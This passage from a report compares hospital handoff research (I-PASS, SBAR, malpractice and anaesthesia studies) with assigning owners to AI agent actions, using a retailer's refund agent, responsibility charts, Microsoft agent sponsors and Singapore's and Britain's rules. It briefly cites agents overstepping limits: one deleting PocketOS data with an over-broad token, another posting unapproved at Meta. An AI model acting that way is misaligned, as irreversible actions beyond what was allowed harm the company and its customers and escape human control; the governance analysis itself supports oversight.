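Tests still under way raise a similar difficulty. An emergency doctor may order a blood culture or a scan whose result arrives after the patient has moved to a ward. Kshatri (2026), in *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, notes that ward staff may know the result is pending without knowing who should read and act on it. Kshatri recommends that a handoff state what is pending, why it matters and who must act. For example, instead of "CT abdomen pending", an entry could explain that the scan is looking for an infected, blocked kidney and that a urologist should be told at once if it finds one. This advice comes from one emergency doctor's non-systematic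 review of the literature, and nobody has tested the framework as a whole. But it takes little effort to follow, and it would have been useful to the doctors in several of the veterans' cases.

### What malpractice claims add

In *Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims*, Humphrey, Sundberg and colleagues (2022) studied a random sample of American claims from 2001 to 2011. The sample contained 498 claims, according to *Improving Patient Handoffs Helps Reduce Malpractice Claims*. The reviewers found a communication failure in 49 per cent of the claims, and 40 per cent of the claims with a communication failure involved a failed handoff. They judged that a handoff tool could have averted 77 per cent of the handoff failures.

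Multiplying these figures shows that failed handoffs played a part in about one claim in five. In about 15 per cent of all claims, a tool might have averted the handoff failure. Clinicians and patients most often failed to get across details such as the diagnosis, how ill the patient was, and what to do if things changed.

The 77 per cent is the weakest of these numbers. The reviewers knew that each case had ended in a claim, and it's easier to spot what a handoff left out when you know what happened next. They had no comparison group of equally poor handoffs that did no harm. Two reviewers read 50 of the cases and agreed in 81 per cent of them on whether miscommunication had occurred, which is reasonable, but that figure doesn't cover whether a tool would have prevented it. Claims are also an unrepresentative sample of medical errors, since most people who suffer one never sue.

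The researchers also had a stake in the answer. Christopher Landrigan, the study's senior author, led the group that studied I-PASS, the structured handoff protocol in question, and disclosed in *Addressing Communication Gaps in Transitions of Care* (2016) that he had advised hospitals through the I-PASS Institute. This doesn't make the judgement wrong, but it's a reason to have somebody else repeat it. A press release from Business Wire went further, with a headline claiming that the study "shows" I-PASS can significantly reduce the likelihood and cost of claims. Humphrey and colleagues had read old files and hadn't tried the protocol on anyone. Trials in working hospitals are much better evidence on that point.

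### Whether handing over does harm in itself

Landrigan has called the handoff at the end of a shift "probably the most dangerous thing you're going to do all day", according to Relias Media's *Many ED Malpractice Claims Are Rooted in Poor Communication*. If that's right, patients whose doctors change should do worse than similar patients whose doctors stay. Surgery is a good place to test this because one anaesthetist sometimes replaces another mid-operation, and the time of the change is recorded.

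*Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combined 14 studies covering more than a million operations and reported that a change of anaesthetist was associated with a 44 per cent higher risk of death or serious complications. That figure deserves some suspicion, because it's hard to see how the eight studies behind it average out at 44 per cent. In the review's own table, six of them have adjusted results between about 11 per cent lower and 12 per cent higher. One of the other two reaches 44 per cent, and the table gives only separate outcomes for the last, ranging from 18 to 45 per cent.

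All but one of the 14 studies were also observational, meaning that researchers compared patients after the fact. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* points out that long operations are both more dangerous and more likely to run past the end of a shift. In *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, a study of heart surgery in Ontario, 6.9 per cent of patients whose anaesthetist changed died within 30 days, compared with 2.2 per cent of the rest. After adjustment the risk was still nearly double. But the anaesthetist changed in only about one operation in fifty, and those operations were probably unusual in ways the records don't fully capture.

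Bias can also make handoffs look safer than they are. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* (Adadja, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,136 emergency visits in Québec City that ended in admission. Before adjustment, 7.8 per cent of patients who changed emergency doctors died, against 9.4 per cent of those who didn't, probably because the sickest patients went to a specialist before any shift ended. After adjustment, a handoff was associated with an 11 per cent higher risk of death, but the confidence interval ran from 6 per cent lower to 30 per cent higher. The data were from 2016 and 2017, and the researchers inferred the handoffs from shift times, so they didn't know how well the doctors had done them. Their conclusion that hospitals should direct improvement efforts elsewhere is stronger than this evidence allows, because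 the interval includes a 30 per cent rise in the risk of death, which would matter a great deal.

The best way to avoid these problems is to choose at random which patients change anaesthetists. Twelve German hospitals did this in the HandiCAP trial, which *JAMA* published in 2022. The trial enrolled 1,817 seriously ill patients who needed major surgery lasting at least two hours. It assigned half to a complete change of anaesthetist during the operation and half to keep the same one. Within 30 days, 30 per cent of those assigned to a handover and 33 per cent of the others had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The result is consistent with anything from about 7 percentage points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to about 2 points more, so a large average harm is unlikely in this setting.

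But the trial left out nights and weekends, when tired staff might do worse, as Melanie Meersch-Dini, who led it, acknowledged in a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials. The researchers told the anaesthetists what information to pass on but not how to do it, and none of the hospitals had a standard protocol. In one way that makes the result more impressive, because the handovers weren't especially polished. But an anaesthetist who takes over during an operation has the patient on the table, the monitors running and a colleague who presumably doesn't leave until the replacement is in place. None of that was true of the resident's imaging results. HandiCAP gives good reason to doubt that handovers are dangerous in themselves, but it is weak evidence about transfers that nobody completes.

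### Where the 80 per cent comes from

People often say that handoffs cause 80 per cent of serious medical errors. The figure goes back at least to 21 October 2010, when the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare (2010) announced a project with ten hospitals and health systems. The center wrote in its press release that "an estimated 80 percent" of serious errors "involve miscommunication" when responsibility for a patient changes hands.

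The ten participants had measured something else. They had checked their own handoffs and found 37 per cent of them defective, according to KFF Health News' *Joint Commission*, which keeps that measurement apart from the 80 per cent estimate. (Even the measurement exists in two versions, because American Medical News (2010) has the Joint Commission's president putting it at 70 per cent.)

Relias Media's *Tackling hand-off communications* reports that the project's leader, Klaus Nether, supported the 80 per cent figure by pointing to the Joint Commission's database of the most serious events, which lists communication breakdowns among the leading causes. But communication covers much more than handoffs. *Investigating the Scope of Resident Patient Care Handoffs within Neurosurgery* gives communication failure of every kind as the primary cause of 65 per cent of the events reported in 2006.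 When the Joint Commission (2014) explained why hospitals should work on handoffs, it cited the database, one insurer's claims and an Australian figure of 11 per cent for communication problems, none of which yields 80 per cent.

Later writers worded the claim more strongly. By 2018, Harvard Business Review's *How one hospital improved patient handoffs for the long term* said that 80 per cent of serious errors "can be traced to" poor communication in handoffs. *Bedside shift report* gives 70 per cent and calls the errors a "direct result" of poor communication. A systematic review by Clapper and Ching challenges the broader belief that most medical errors come from communication failure. PSNet's *Debunking the myth* (2019), an American government summary of that review, notes that nobody knows what share of errors is caused mainly by communication failure.

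Even the original, careful wording supports less than it seems to. If 37 per cent of handoffs are defective, and the defects are independent, a patient who goes through four handoffs during a stay has about an 84 per cent chance of at least one defective handoff. Most patients would then have a bad handoff in their records, whether they came to harm or went home well. The 80 per cent figure is reasonable evidence that experienced people routinely see poor handoffs around serious errors. But a hospital can't use it to work out how many errors it would prevent by fixing handoffs, and it's no basis for estimating the risk when AI agents pass work to one another.

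### Five ways to lose responsibility

The hospital evidence shows how responsibility gets lost better than it shows how often this happens. The table lists five failures and how each could happen with the retailer's refunds. The boarding example comes from Smith and colleagues, and the other hospital cases from Powell and colleagues.

| Failure | In a hospital | With the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
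| Lost information | An emergency doctor put an abnormal scan in the body of a note instead of the assessment. The patient's regular doctor read the note and missed it. | The payment tool receives an account number without the email it came from. |
| Two presumed owners | A skin specialist advised that a patient come to the clinic. Neither the specialist nor the regular doctor ordered the visit. | Support and finance each leave the account check to the other. |
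| No acceptance | A patient waits in the emergency department, and it's unclear whether the ward team has taken over. | The agent sends a doubtful refund to finance and closes the ticket before anyone in finance has picked it up. |
| An absent owner | Imaging results went to a resident who had left. | Warnings about wrong payments go to a manager who has changed jobs. |
| Receipt without action | A clinician processed a batch of results at once, missed a positive stool test and didn't order a colonoscopy. | A finance clerk opens the warning, takes a phone call and never contacts the bank. |

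A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. Copying every warning to a second person protects against an absent owner, but it may also create two presumed owners, as the double alerts in Houston perhaps did. It also gives everyone more messages to read. One clinician in the veterans' cases was getting more than 100 notices a day, and someone with that many will open some without acting on them.

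## What structured handoff protocols changed in hospitals

The best-tested remedy for poor handoffs is I-PASS, which Christopher Landrigan, Amy Starmer and colleagues developed for residents, the junior doctors who provide day-to-day care in teaching hospitals. According to Harvard Medical School, residents already learned a set format for taking a patient's history and presenting a case, but rarely used a similar format to hand off patients at the end of a shift. I-PASS gives them a structured handoff, with required fields and a check that the receiver has understood.

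Each letter stands for something the two doctors must cover. The patient in the table is an invented six-year-old with asthma.

| Element | What the doctors cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How worried the receiver should be | She is a "watcher": stable now, but she could get worse. |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is here, what has happened and the plan | She came in this morning with an asthma attack. She is on oxygen and needs her inhaler every two hours. |
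| Action list | What the receiver has to do | Examine her at 10 pm and try turning the oxygen down. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | If she needs the inhaler every hour, call intensive care. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver repeats the main points in their own words | She's a watcher, I see her at ten, and I call intensive care if she needs the inhaler hourly. |

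With the contingency plan, the night doctor doesn't have to work out what the day team has already thought through. The synthesis lets the departing doctor notice a misunderstanding in time to correct it.

The mnemonic was only one of seven parts of the programme that hospitals adopted:

- the mnemonic itself, which set the order of both the written form and the conversation
- a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handoff technique
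- an hour of role-play and simulated handoffs
- a computer module for private study
- training for the senior doctors who would teach the method
- observation forms, which senior doctors used to watch real handoffs and give feedback
- a campaign to change habits on the wards, with a logo and posters

Every hospital introduced all seven parts together, so the developers couldn't tell which mattered most. Anyone who copies only the form may miss the part that did.

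### The nine-hospital study

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then counted for another six months at the same time of year as the first count. At each hospital, a research nurse looked for errors in patients' records and orders, incident reports, and reports from nurses and residents. Two doctors then classified each suspected incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change.

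The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events (errors that harmed a patient) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Nonpreventable adverse events (harm from treatment without an error) | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Errors in procedures | 1.5 | 1.6 |
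| Falls | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Infections caught in hospital | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable adverse events by 30 per cent, or about one fewer event per 70 admissions. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

Medication errors, errors in procedures, falls and infections didn't change significantly. This is a large exception, because medication errors made up nearly half of all errors at the start. It makes some sense, since the night doctor can learn from a good handoff what the day team suspects, but a handoff can't do much to stop a doctor from typing the wrong dose. Errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to zero, and it's hard to see how better handoffs could eliminate these completely. A change in how people recorded or classified errors may explain part of the drop.

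Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, and errors fell significantly at six. The error rate rose at two of the others, but the increases were not statistically significant. One hospital improved far more than the rest, from 54 errors per 100 admissions to 30. Without it, the overall fall would have been about 17 per cent.

The study's main weakness is its before-and-after design, with no control group of similar wards that carried on as usual over the same months. Anything else that made the hospitals safer in that period would look like an effect of I-PASS. Starmer and colleagues started the programme in three waves, which makes it less likely that a single outside event explains the result. They also counted at the same time of year, which removes the effect of winter illnesses. Neither precaution helps if hospitals that were paying more attention to safety also improved in other ways.

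Nonpreventable events, meaning harm that no error caused, hardly fell. They should have fallen too if the nurses had become less thorough or the patients had been healthier, so this counts against both explanations. It doesn't rule out some other safety improvement, which would also reduce preventable harm without affecting the rest.

The check also depends on telling preventable harm from nonpreventable harm, and the two doctors who did this agreed in only 72 per cent of cases. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa:

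kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it was 0.44, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time: (0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. When the doctors decided whether an incident was an adverse event, a lesser error or neither, kappa was 0.47. This moderate agreement is less of a problem than it looks, because the doctors didn't know which period a case came from, and random disagreement tends to hide a real difference more than to create a false one. The research nurses are a bigger concern because they knew whether the programme had started and chose which incidents the doctors saw.

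The programme probably did reduce errors at these hospitals. How much it reduced them is less certain.

### The 32-hospital follow-up

Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the I-PASS program beyond children's wards in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023). They chose 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, from 80 applicants and gave each one outside coaching for about 18 months. Handoff-related adverse events fell by 47 per cent. Minor events dropped from 17.5 to 9.3 per resident per year, and major events from 1.7 to 0.9.

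This result is weaker than the earlier one because nobody checked patients' records. Residents reported at the end of each ward rotation how many of their patients had been harmed by a problematic handoff, so the count includes only harm that they noticed, remembered and blamed on the handoff. By the second half of the study, these residents had been trained and knew what the project hoped to find. The training might also have made them better at spotting handoff failures, which would raise the count. About 59 per cent responded, and only 245 of the 1,942 reports came from before the programme began.

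Starmer and colleagues reply that observers also saw the handoffs improve, and that the fall is similar in size to those in their earlier studies, which used more thorough methods. But the observers also knew about the programme, and were the senior doctors each hospital had recruited to promote it. Starmer, Landrigan and four co-authors hold shares in a company that trains hospitals in I-PASS. They designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no stake in it did the analysis.

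The follow-up is more convincing about behaviour. Doctors reliably covered all five elements in 20 per cent of observed spoken handoffs before the programme and 66 per cent afterwards. For written handoffs, the figure rose from 10 to 74 per cent. About a third of spoken handoffs still did not meet that standard, despite the coaching and the presence of observers.

### Better handoffs without better outcomes

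Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, adapted the form for bone and joint surgery at two trauma centres. They built it into the electronic record, added fields for antibiotics and blood thinners, and launched it by email. Eighteen months later, eight of the nine elements they tracked appeared more often than before. But rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients from before the change and the 972 from after it.

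This is weak evidence that I-PASS doesn't work. Readmissions and infections depend on many things besides handoffs. The researchers didn't measure preventable harm because they couldn't afford to have nurses read every record. Even if they had measured it, and the new form had reduced it as much as the full programme did in the nine hospitals, a study this small would more likely than not have missed the change. The email launch also involved much less than the full programme.

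Stenquist and colleagues mention another limit of most of this research, including the nine-hospital study. Their method measured whether a handoff contained the right elements, but not whether the information about the patient was true.

### SBAR and the wider evidence

Nurses more often use SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). A nurse calling a doctor about the girl with asthma might say that she is breathing faster (situation), that she came in this morning with an attack (background), that she seems to be tiring (assessment) and that the doctor should come now (recommendation). The basic version has no step for the receiver, though in some variants the receiver repeats the information back.

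*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covers research on both protocols up to mid-2024. It describes an earlier systematic review of SBAR that found 11 studies, five of which reported significantly better patient outcomes. A second systematic review examined whether people who learn SBAR use it correctly. It found large improvements only in classrooms, with small to moderate gains on working wards. Ten of its 28 studies measured patient outcomes, but none of those ten checked whether staff were using SBAR correctly, so a poor result could mean either that the method failed or that staff didn't follow it.

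A trial in seven German intensive care wards was better designed than most. Doctors used tablets with an SBAR-style checklist during some periods, and the same tablets with a checklist about matters such as vaccination and insurance during others. Any benefit from having a new device or taking part in a study would therefore appear with both checklists. Over 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and returns to intensive care did not differ significantly between the two. The doctors had received only brief instructions for using the tablets.

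AHRQ's reviewers have low certainty in the evidence that SBAR improves safety and moderate certainty in the evidence for I-PASS. They first rated I-PASS low too, because most of the studies only compare results before and after its introduction. They raised the rating partly because the theory behind it is strong and similar practices have worked in aviation, which are fair reasons to expect a benefit but don't measure it. Only two randomised trials have tested I-PASS, and neither found a significant effect on patients, though many of the outcomes they measured would be slow to respond to better handoffs. Most of the favourable results come from the people who developed the programme. An early version cut errors by 46 per cent at a single hospital, and the same group later found half that reduction across nine hospitals.

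*Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the review, adds that the evidence on patient outcomes from I-PASS comes only from handoffs between doctors. It is unknown whether I-PASS would have the same effect on outcomes in handoffs between nurses.

*Daily handover in surgery* (Ryan, McHugh and colleagues, 2024) found 41 studies of surgical handover, 38 of which compared handovers before and after a change. In 11 of them, the only change was a new document. The quality of the research hadn't improved in ten years.

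### Time, resistance and decay

Most measurements don't support doctors' frequent objection that structured handoffs take too long. Besides the nine-hospital study, several others in AHRQ's review found little or no extra time per handoff. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* reports that bedside handovers fell from about six minutes to four when a children's ward combined SBAR with an electronic early-warning score. However, AHRQ PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017) summarises an analysis that includes a warning that structured handoffs can take longer and can still leave things out.

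Setting up the programme takes far more time. Fitzgerald, Banerjee and colleagues introduced I-PASS to 567 senior doctors at a children's hospital (*Effect of a Multispecialty Faculty Handoff Initiative on Safety Culture*, 2022). Their department set aside 20 hours a week for the first six months and 10 hours a week for the next eight months, a total of nearly 900 hours, not counting the doctors' training time. A hospital typically needs two or three years to put I-PASS in place, according to *I-PASS Reduces Harm and Improves Communication*.

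At an average of 2.5 minutes per patient, total handoff time also depends on how many patients a doctor covers. In the nine-hospital study, a resident handed over about 11 patients at a time, which takes less than half an hour. A doctor who covers 100 patients overnight would need more than four hours.

*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital where the full I-PASS programme wasn't feasible. The hospital instead gave its experienced doctors a written I-PASS form and an accompanying chat message. In a survey, 79 per cent of those who answered were satisfied with handoffs, but doctors used the form only 45 per cent of the time and abandoned it when the pilot ended. One doctor described "a ton of work with very little to no improvement in handoff".

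Their reasons seem good. The form repeated the patient's notes, and it called for an entry on every patient when the night doctor mainly needed to know about the few who might get worse. Some doctors suspected nobody on the night shift was reading it. Many preferred the chat, because they could attach a message to the patient's record and see the other doctor reply. They no longer filled in the required fields, but the reply still gave them something close to acceptance.

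Among the senior doctors Fitzgerald and colleagues studied at a children's hospital, the share of observed handoffs with all five elements rose from 62 to 100 per cent in nine months, and the time per patient didn't change. So experience alone doesn't explain why the city doctors gave up. The children's hospital's leaders expected everyone to take part, every doctor completed the training, and colleagues watched handoffs and commented on them. The 100 per cent figure probably overstates how complete handoffs are on an ordinary night, though, and the project didn't count medical errors.

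Fewer people adopt the method when leaders only recommend it. *Development, Implementation and Impact of an I-PASS Based Patient Handoff Initiative* (Adler, Stone and Larson, 2023) describes offering it to 100 animal hospitals, 54 of which adopted it. Some staff thought the written document was redundant.

It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Harvard Medical School reports that the hospitals in the 32-hospital study were still using I-PASS a year after the study ended. The orthopaedic surgeons kept filling in most of the form for 18 months, with regular reminders and polite emails to people who skipped it. They completed the contingency plan less often over time, though still more often than before the change. Stenquist and colleagues suggest that staff may not have known the term, or that most patients may have seemed too stable to need a plan.

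Nearly all of this evidence is about shift changes, when one doctor replaces another of the same kind on the same ward. AHRQ's reviewers excluded transfers between departments, where the new team provides a different type of care. Standardising handoffs from the operating room to intensive care has improved information exchange and reduced errors in selected groups of patients, according to *Handoffs and transitions in critical care (HATRICC)*, the plan for a study to test this more widely.

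### What may carry over to AI agents

None of these studies involved AI agents, so a company can't use the 23 or 47 per cent figures to predict what a structured handoff would do for its own agents. But some of the ways I-PASS helps doctors have clear counterparts in software.

Required fields are the easiest part of a hospital handoff protocol to copy. Hospitals needed years of coaching to get staff to comply, but a payment tool can largely avoid that problem by rejecting any request with an empty field. A complete form may still be wrong, though. If the retailer had required the refund agent to supply a verified account number, the agent might well have entered the stranger's number and marked it as verified. Hospitals could treat completeness as a rough sign of care because a doctor who fills in every field has usually thought about the patient. A language model can fill in every field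 whether or not the contents are right, so the retailer would have to check them against another source.

Contingency plans also work well for agents, since software is good at following a rule such as "if the name on the account doesn't match the customer's, hold the payment and tell the support manager". An agent also won't skip them out of boredom. The danger is closer to what the city doctors complained about, because an agent could hand off 2,000 refunds a day, each with a page of plausible contingencies that no person reads.

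The payment tool's confirmation was a form of read-back. It would have caught a garbled digit, but not a correctly transmitted account number that belonged to the wrong person. The synthesis step in I-PASS is more useful because the receiver brings some independent understanding. A tool that returned the account holder's name would come closer to that. A second copy of the same model might not, since it could make the same mistake.

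In the nine-hospital study, diagnostic errors fell but medication errors barely changed. The refund error, paying the right amount to the wrong account, is more like ordering the right drug at the wrong dose than missing a diagnosis. A handoff form may therefore help more when an agent passes on a case that needs judgement, such as a disputed return, than when it passes on a payment instruction.

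Other parts of a hospital handoff have no real equivalent among AI agents. A resident who repeats the plan back also takes on a professional duty to the patient, whereas an agent can produce a perfect synthesis without taking on any duty. Even among doctors, the form alone doesn't create that duty. None of its five headings records who is now responsible for the patient, because the rota already assigns responsibility at a change of shift. Stenquist and colleagues read 74 safety reports from before their new form was introduced and found that confusion about which clinician was responsible was among the most common communication problems.

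Training is also hard to copy, even though a company can rewrite an agent's instructions and test the result in an afternoon, much faster than running a workshop. Much of the I-PASS programme was about what doctors expected of one another, and it gave senior colleagues a reason to be present and correct them. The city hospital left most of that out, and its doctors went back to their old habits.

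Doctors who meet in person can also ask about things that no form includes. The resident taking over the girl with asthma can ask whether her parents seem worried, and then go and look at her. A company could let a receiving agent send questions back, but only while the copy that did the work is still running.

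## Naming one owner for each action

The retailer had no equivalent of a hospital's rota for its refund agent. Support knew who managed the agent and finance knew who managed the payment tool, but no one had decided who answered for sending money to a particular account. A company can fill that gap in six steps:

1. List every kind of action the agent can take.
2. Mark where each one crosses a boundary between teams, companies or systems.
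3. Name one action owner for each.
4. Give that role the power to stop the action and, where possible, reverse it.
5. Name a deputy.
6. Decide what happens when the owner leaves.

The list should cover everything the agent's permissions allow, which may be more than anyone wants it to do. PocketOS, for example, thought its token could only change web addresses. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls these possible actions the agent's "action-space" and bases it on the agent's tools and its permissions on them. It also separates reading from writing, which helps keep the list short. An agent that only reads a database may need one line, while one that edits it needs a line for each kind of change.

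The retailer needs an owner for each kind of action, so that it doesn't have to decide who owns each of its 2,000 refunds a day. If a kind of action has no owner, the agent shouldn't be able to take it. IMDA similarly advises companies to refuse, by default, any new action that no approval policy covers.

Marking the boundaries shows where two teams might each rely on the other to check an action, and where an action becomes hard to undo, as a refund does once the money goes to the bank.

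The owner should be a role, such as payments manager, with an up-to-date record of who holds it. It shouldn't be a whole department, because nobody in it knows who is supposed to respond.

Reid and colleagues list the powers that people overseeing agents need: to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to a tool, roll back steps that haven't yet taken effect and switch to manual working. Without these, they warn, a person can approve actions but can't meaningfully intervene. The owner also needs time to act. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too fast for any owner to stop even with all these powers, so an irreversible action usually needs a built-in delay.

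A deputy takes over the whole job, with the same powers, while the owner is away. Only one of them should hold the job at a time. The refund agent works through the night, so the retailer needs either somebody on duty or a rule that holds large payments until morning. The deputy also needs enough time for the extra work. The covering clinician who received more than 200 notices didn't have enough time and missed an abnormal result.

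When an owner resigns, the personnel system should prompt the company to name a successor. If nobody has accepted the role by a set date, the agent should lose the permissions that go with it. Losing them would be inconvenient, which gives somebody a reason to fill the role.

### Choosing between the candidates

Four parties could own the refund payment: the team that runs the agent, the owner of the payment tool, the person who made the request and a central AI team. The table compares them by who can stop the payment, who has the context to judge it and who bears the loss. It assumes the retailer charges mistaken payments to finance's budget.

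| Candidate | Can it stop the payment? | Does it have the context? | Does it bear the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, which runs the agent | It can switch the agent off, but it can't hold or recall a payment. | Yes. It has the ticket and the order history. | Only indirectly, through complaints and extra work. |
| Finance, which owns the payment tool | Yes, until the money leaves. Then it can ask the bank for help. | Very little. It sees an amount and an account number. | Yes. |
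| The customer, who made the request | No. | The customer knows the right account, but not which one the agent chose. | Yes, until the retailer pays again. |
| A central AI team | It can switch off any agent, but it can't hold a payment. | It knows how the model tends to fail, but nothing about the ticket. | No. |

The customer can't own the retailer's payment. But with an internal agent, the person who made the request may be the best owner. The engineer at Meta who asked the agent a technical question was well placed to judge the answer and could have owned the decision to post it if the tool had waited for approval.

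A central AI team is better suited to owning the controls that every agent shares, such as the emergency shutdown, than to owning each agent's actions. Putting it in charge of every action would give all the company's agents the same owner. But the team would be answering for refunds, insurance claims and software changes without doing any of that work, and it wouldn't bear the loss from a wrong refund.

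That leaves support and finance, and neither does well on all three questions. The company can change some of the answers by changing a permission to grant a power, or by moving a loss from one budget to another. Context that comes from experience is harder to move. Deciding whether the customer or the courier damaged a chair takes someone who has seen a lot of returned chairs, so support should own the decision that a refund is due.

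The account number is different because the only things finance doesn't know are where the number came from and whose name is on the account. Sending finance that information is easier than giving support control of the payment tool. It also keeps the usual rule that whoever starts a payment doesn't approve it.

A reasonable rule is that an irreversible action should belong to the last role able to stop it, and the company should give that role any context it lacks. A reversible action can belong to whoever understands the case best.

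### The refund agent's ownership table

Applied to the refund agent, the rule gives this table.

| What the agent does | Boundary | Action owner | How the owner can stop or reverse it | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads tickets and order histories | Customer to support | Refunds manager | Cuts off the agent's access, though this can't undo a leak | Support shift leader |
| Decides whether a refund is due, and how much | None | Refunds manager | Holds the ticket or corrects the amount before payment | Support shift leader |
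| Sends money to an account | Support to finance, then finance to the bank | Payments manager | Holds the payment, blocks the agent from the payment tool or asks the bank to return the money | Duty accountant |
| Writes to the customer and closes the ticket | Support to customer | Refunds manager | Reopens the ticket and corrects the message | Support shift leader |
| Attempts anything else | Unknown | Head of the central AI team | Keeps unlisted actions blocked and can shut the agent down | On-call engineer |

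If the payments manager leaves, the finance director holds the role until a successor accepts it. The head of support does the same if the refunds manager leaves.

Under this table, the payments manager would answer for the 4,800 dollars. She would pay the customer, contact the bank and find out what went wrong. She might well conclude that support's instructions to the agent were at fault. She can't rewrite those instructions, but she can block the agent from using the payment tool until the refunds manager rewrites them.

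### Responsibility charts

Many companies already record this kind of decision in a responsibility chart, or RACI chart. Each row is a task and each column is a role. A letter in each cell shows what the role does:

- Responsible: does the work.
- Accountable: answers for the result and has the final say.
- Consulted: gives advice before the work is done.
- Informed: hears about it afterwards.

The support staff who configure the agent would be responsible for the refund payment, since the agent can't answer for anything itself. The payments manager would be accountable. She would consult the refunds manager about doubtful tickets and inform the customer once the refund had been sent.

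Each row should have only one accountable person, though several people can share any of the other letters. Companies often break this rule because a second name looks like extra protection, or because leaving out a senior person looks rude. But if the head of support and the payments manager are both accountable, each can reasonably assume that the other is checking account numbers. The two doctors who received the same alert in Houston may have made the same assumption about each other. And if one manager wants to suspend the agent on a Friday evening and the other doesn't, nobody has the final say.

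A chart can name one accountable owner in every row and still fail. A row labelled "run the refund agent" covers five actions with different boundaries. Marking someone as accountable in the chart also doesn't give them access to the payment tool.

### Sponsors and departments

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a service that gives agents identities on a company's network, requires each agent to have a sponsor, a person who is accountable for it. The sponsor understands what the agent is for and decides whether the company still needs it. A separate, optional technical owner handles settings and credentials.

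A company can't create an agent identity without a sponsor. If someone creates the identity through an app and doesn't name a sponsor, that person becomes the sponsor. The sponsor may therefore be a developer who has never processed a refund.

The sponsor can disable an agent, which covers part of what an action owner needs. According to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) by Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft clarified in September that sponsors can't switch an agent back on; a technical owner or an administrator has to do it. This is sensible for safety, since a sponsor in doubt can stop the agent and a second person must agree before it restarts. But disabling an agent doesn't recall a payment it has already sent, and the sponsor's role doesn't extend to the finance department's tool.

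Microsoft also allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's rights. A company could therefore meet the requirement by naming a group instead of one person. Extra sponsors are useful as backups if the company records which one is in charge.

Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains that when a sponsor leaves the company, the system passes the role to that person's manager. This would have helped in the veterans' hospitals, where results went to a trainee who had left. But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says the transfer happens silently unless the company sets up automatic emails to the manager and any co-sponsors. Without those emails, the manager may be recorded as the agent's sponsor without knowing about the role or having agreed to it.

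Singapore's framework is less strict about who the owner is. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". A department contains many people, and a supervising agent can't accept consequences, so a company that chooses either still needs to name a person. The framework does keep organisations and people accountable for what agents do, and it divides the work among senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users.

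It also describes how the accounting firm PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for the application's responsible use and for making sure people oversee it. A risk team advises on controls, and a technical group called the AI Factory builds and monitors the system. Subject specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it.

On a responsibility chart, the use case owner would be accountable and the risk team consulted. This arrangement probably works well for reports, because a specialist reads every draft and a bad paragraph is easy to delete. No specialist checks the refund agent's work, and its mistakes have effects outside the company. A single owner for the whole application would not work closely enough with the account number to catch the error.

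### Named managers in British finance

Britain has tried naming responsible individuals on a much larger scale. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The result was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

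The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers as part of the Bank of England. Its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a system in which regulators approve the people in a firm's most senior roles. Each person has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of how it is managed. Some responsibilities, such as outsourcing, must always be assigned to someone. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, and they remain answerable for how they delegate.

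The regime covers AI agents, though it doesn't mention them. One of its senior roles includes a firm's internal operations and technology, so the person in that role would probably answer for many of the firm's agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main regulator, reminded firms that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for the firm's obligations when it uses agents.

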